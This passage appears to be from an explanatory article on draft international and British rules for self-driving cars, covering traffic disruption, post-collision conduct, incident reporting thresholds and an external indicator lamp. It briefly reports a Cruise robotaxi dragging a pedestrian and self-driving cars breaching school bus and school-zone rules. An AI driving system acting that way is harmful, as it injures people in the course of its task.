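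The regulations require that a car not disrupt traffic unreasonably, so a manufacturer cannot satisfy them by making a car that stops whenever anyone is near. Proposed British guidance distinguishes disruption from normal interaction. A car may join a motorway from a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though others have to adjust their speed (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)). These examples are uncontroversial, but they do not settle how long a car may wait for a pedestrian at the kerb who may be waiting for a bus.

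The draft describes the car as "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" after a collision. Remaining stationary would have prevented the Cruise taxi from dragging the pedestrian. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that emergency services may take a long time to arrive in some places, so the safety case also needs to cover the wait.

Once the cars are in service, manufacturers must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. The reporting thresholds in the draft include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers these thresholds too broad, because they could include someone who buys a plaster at a pharmacy. Thresholds based only on harm can also be too narrow, because they would miss the school bus violations and the 126 breaches near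 schools in the example above.

The guidance will become final in March 2027 at the earliest, when the UN forum may adopt it (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain has also found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 lack instructions for assessing them. A new working group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and to propose amendments by January 2029. Its topics include remote assistance, priority vehicles, end-to-end AI, indicators that give warning before anyone is hurt, and signals from the car to people outside.

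Japan has proposed technical requirements for a lamp that shows when a car is driving itself. In surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany, about 70% of respondents supported making self-driving cars identifiable from outside. The lamp would help police and other road users, but it could also make the cars easier to exploit, so a manufacturer that fits one should then recount how often people step out late in front of its cars.
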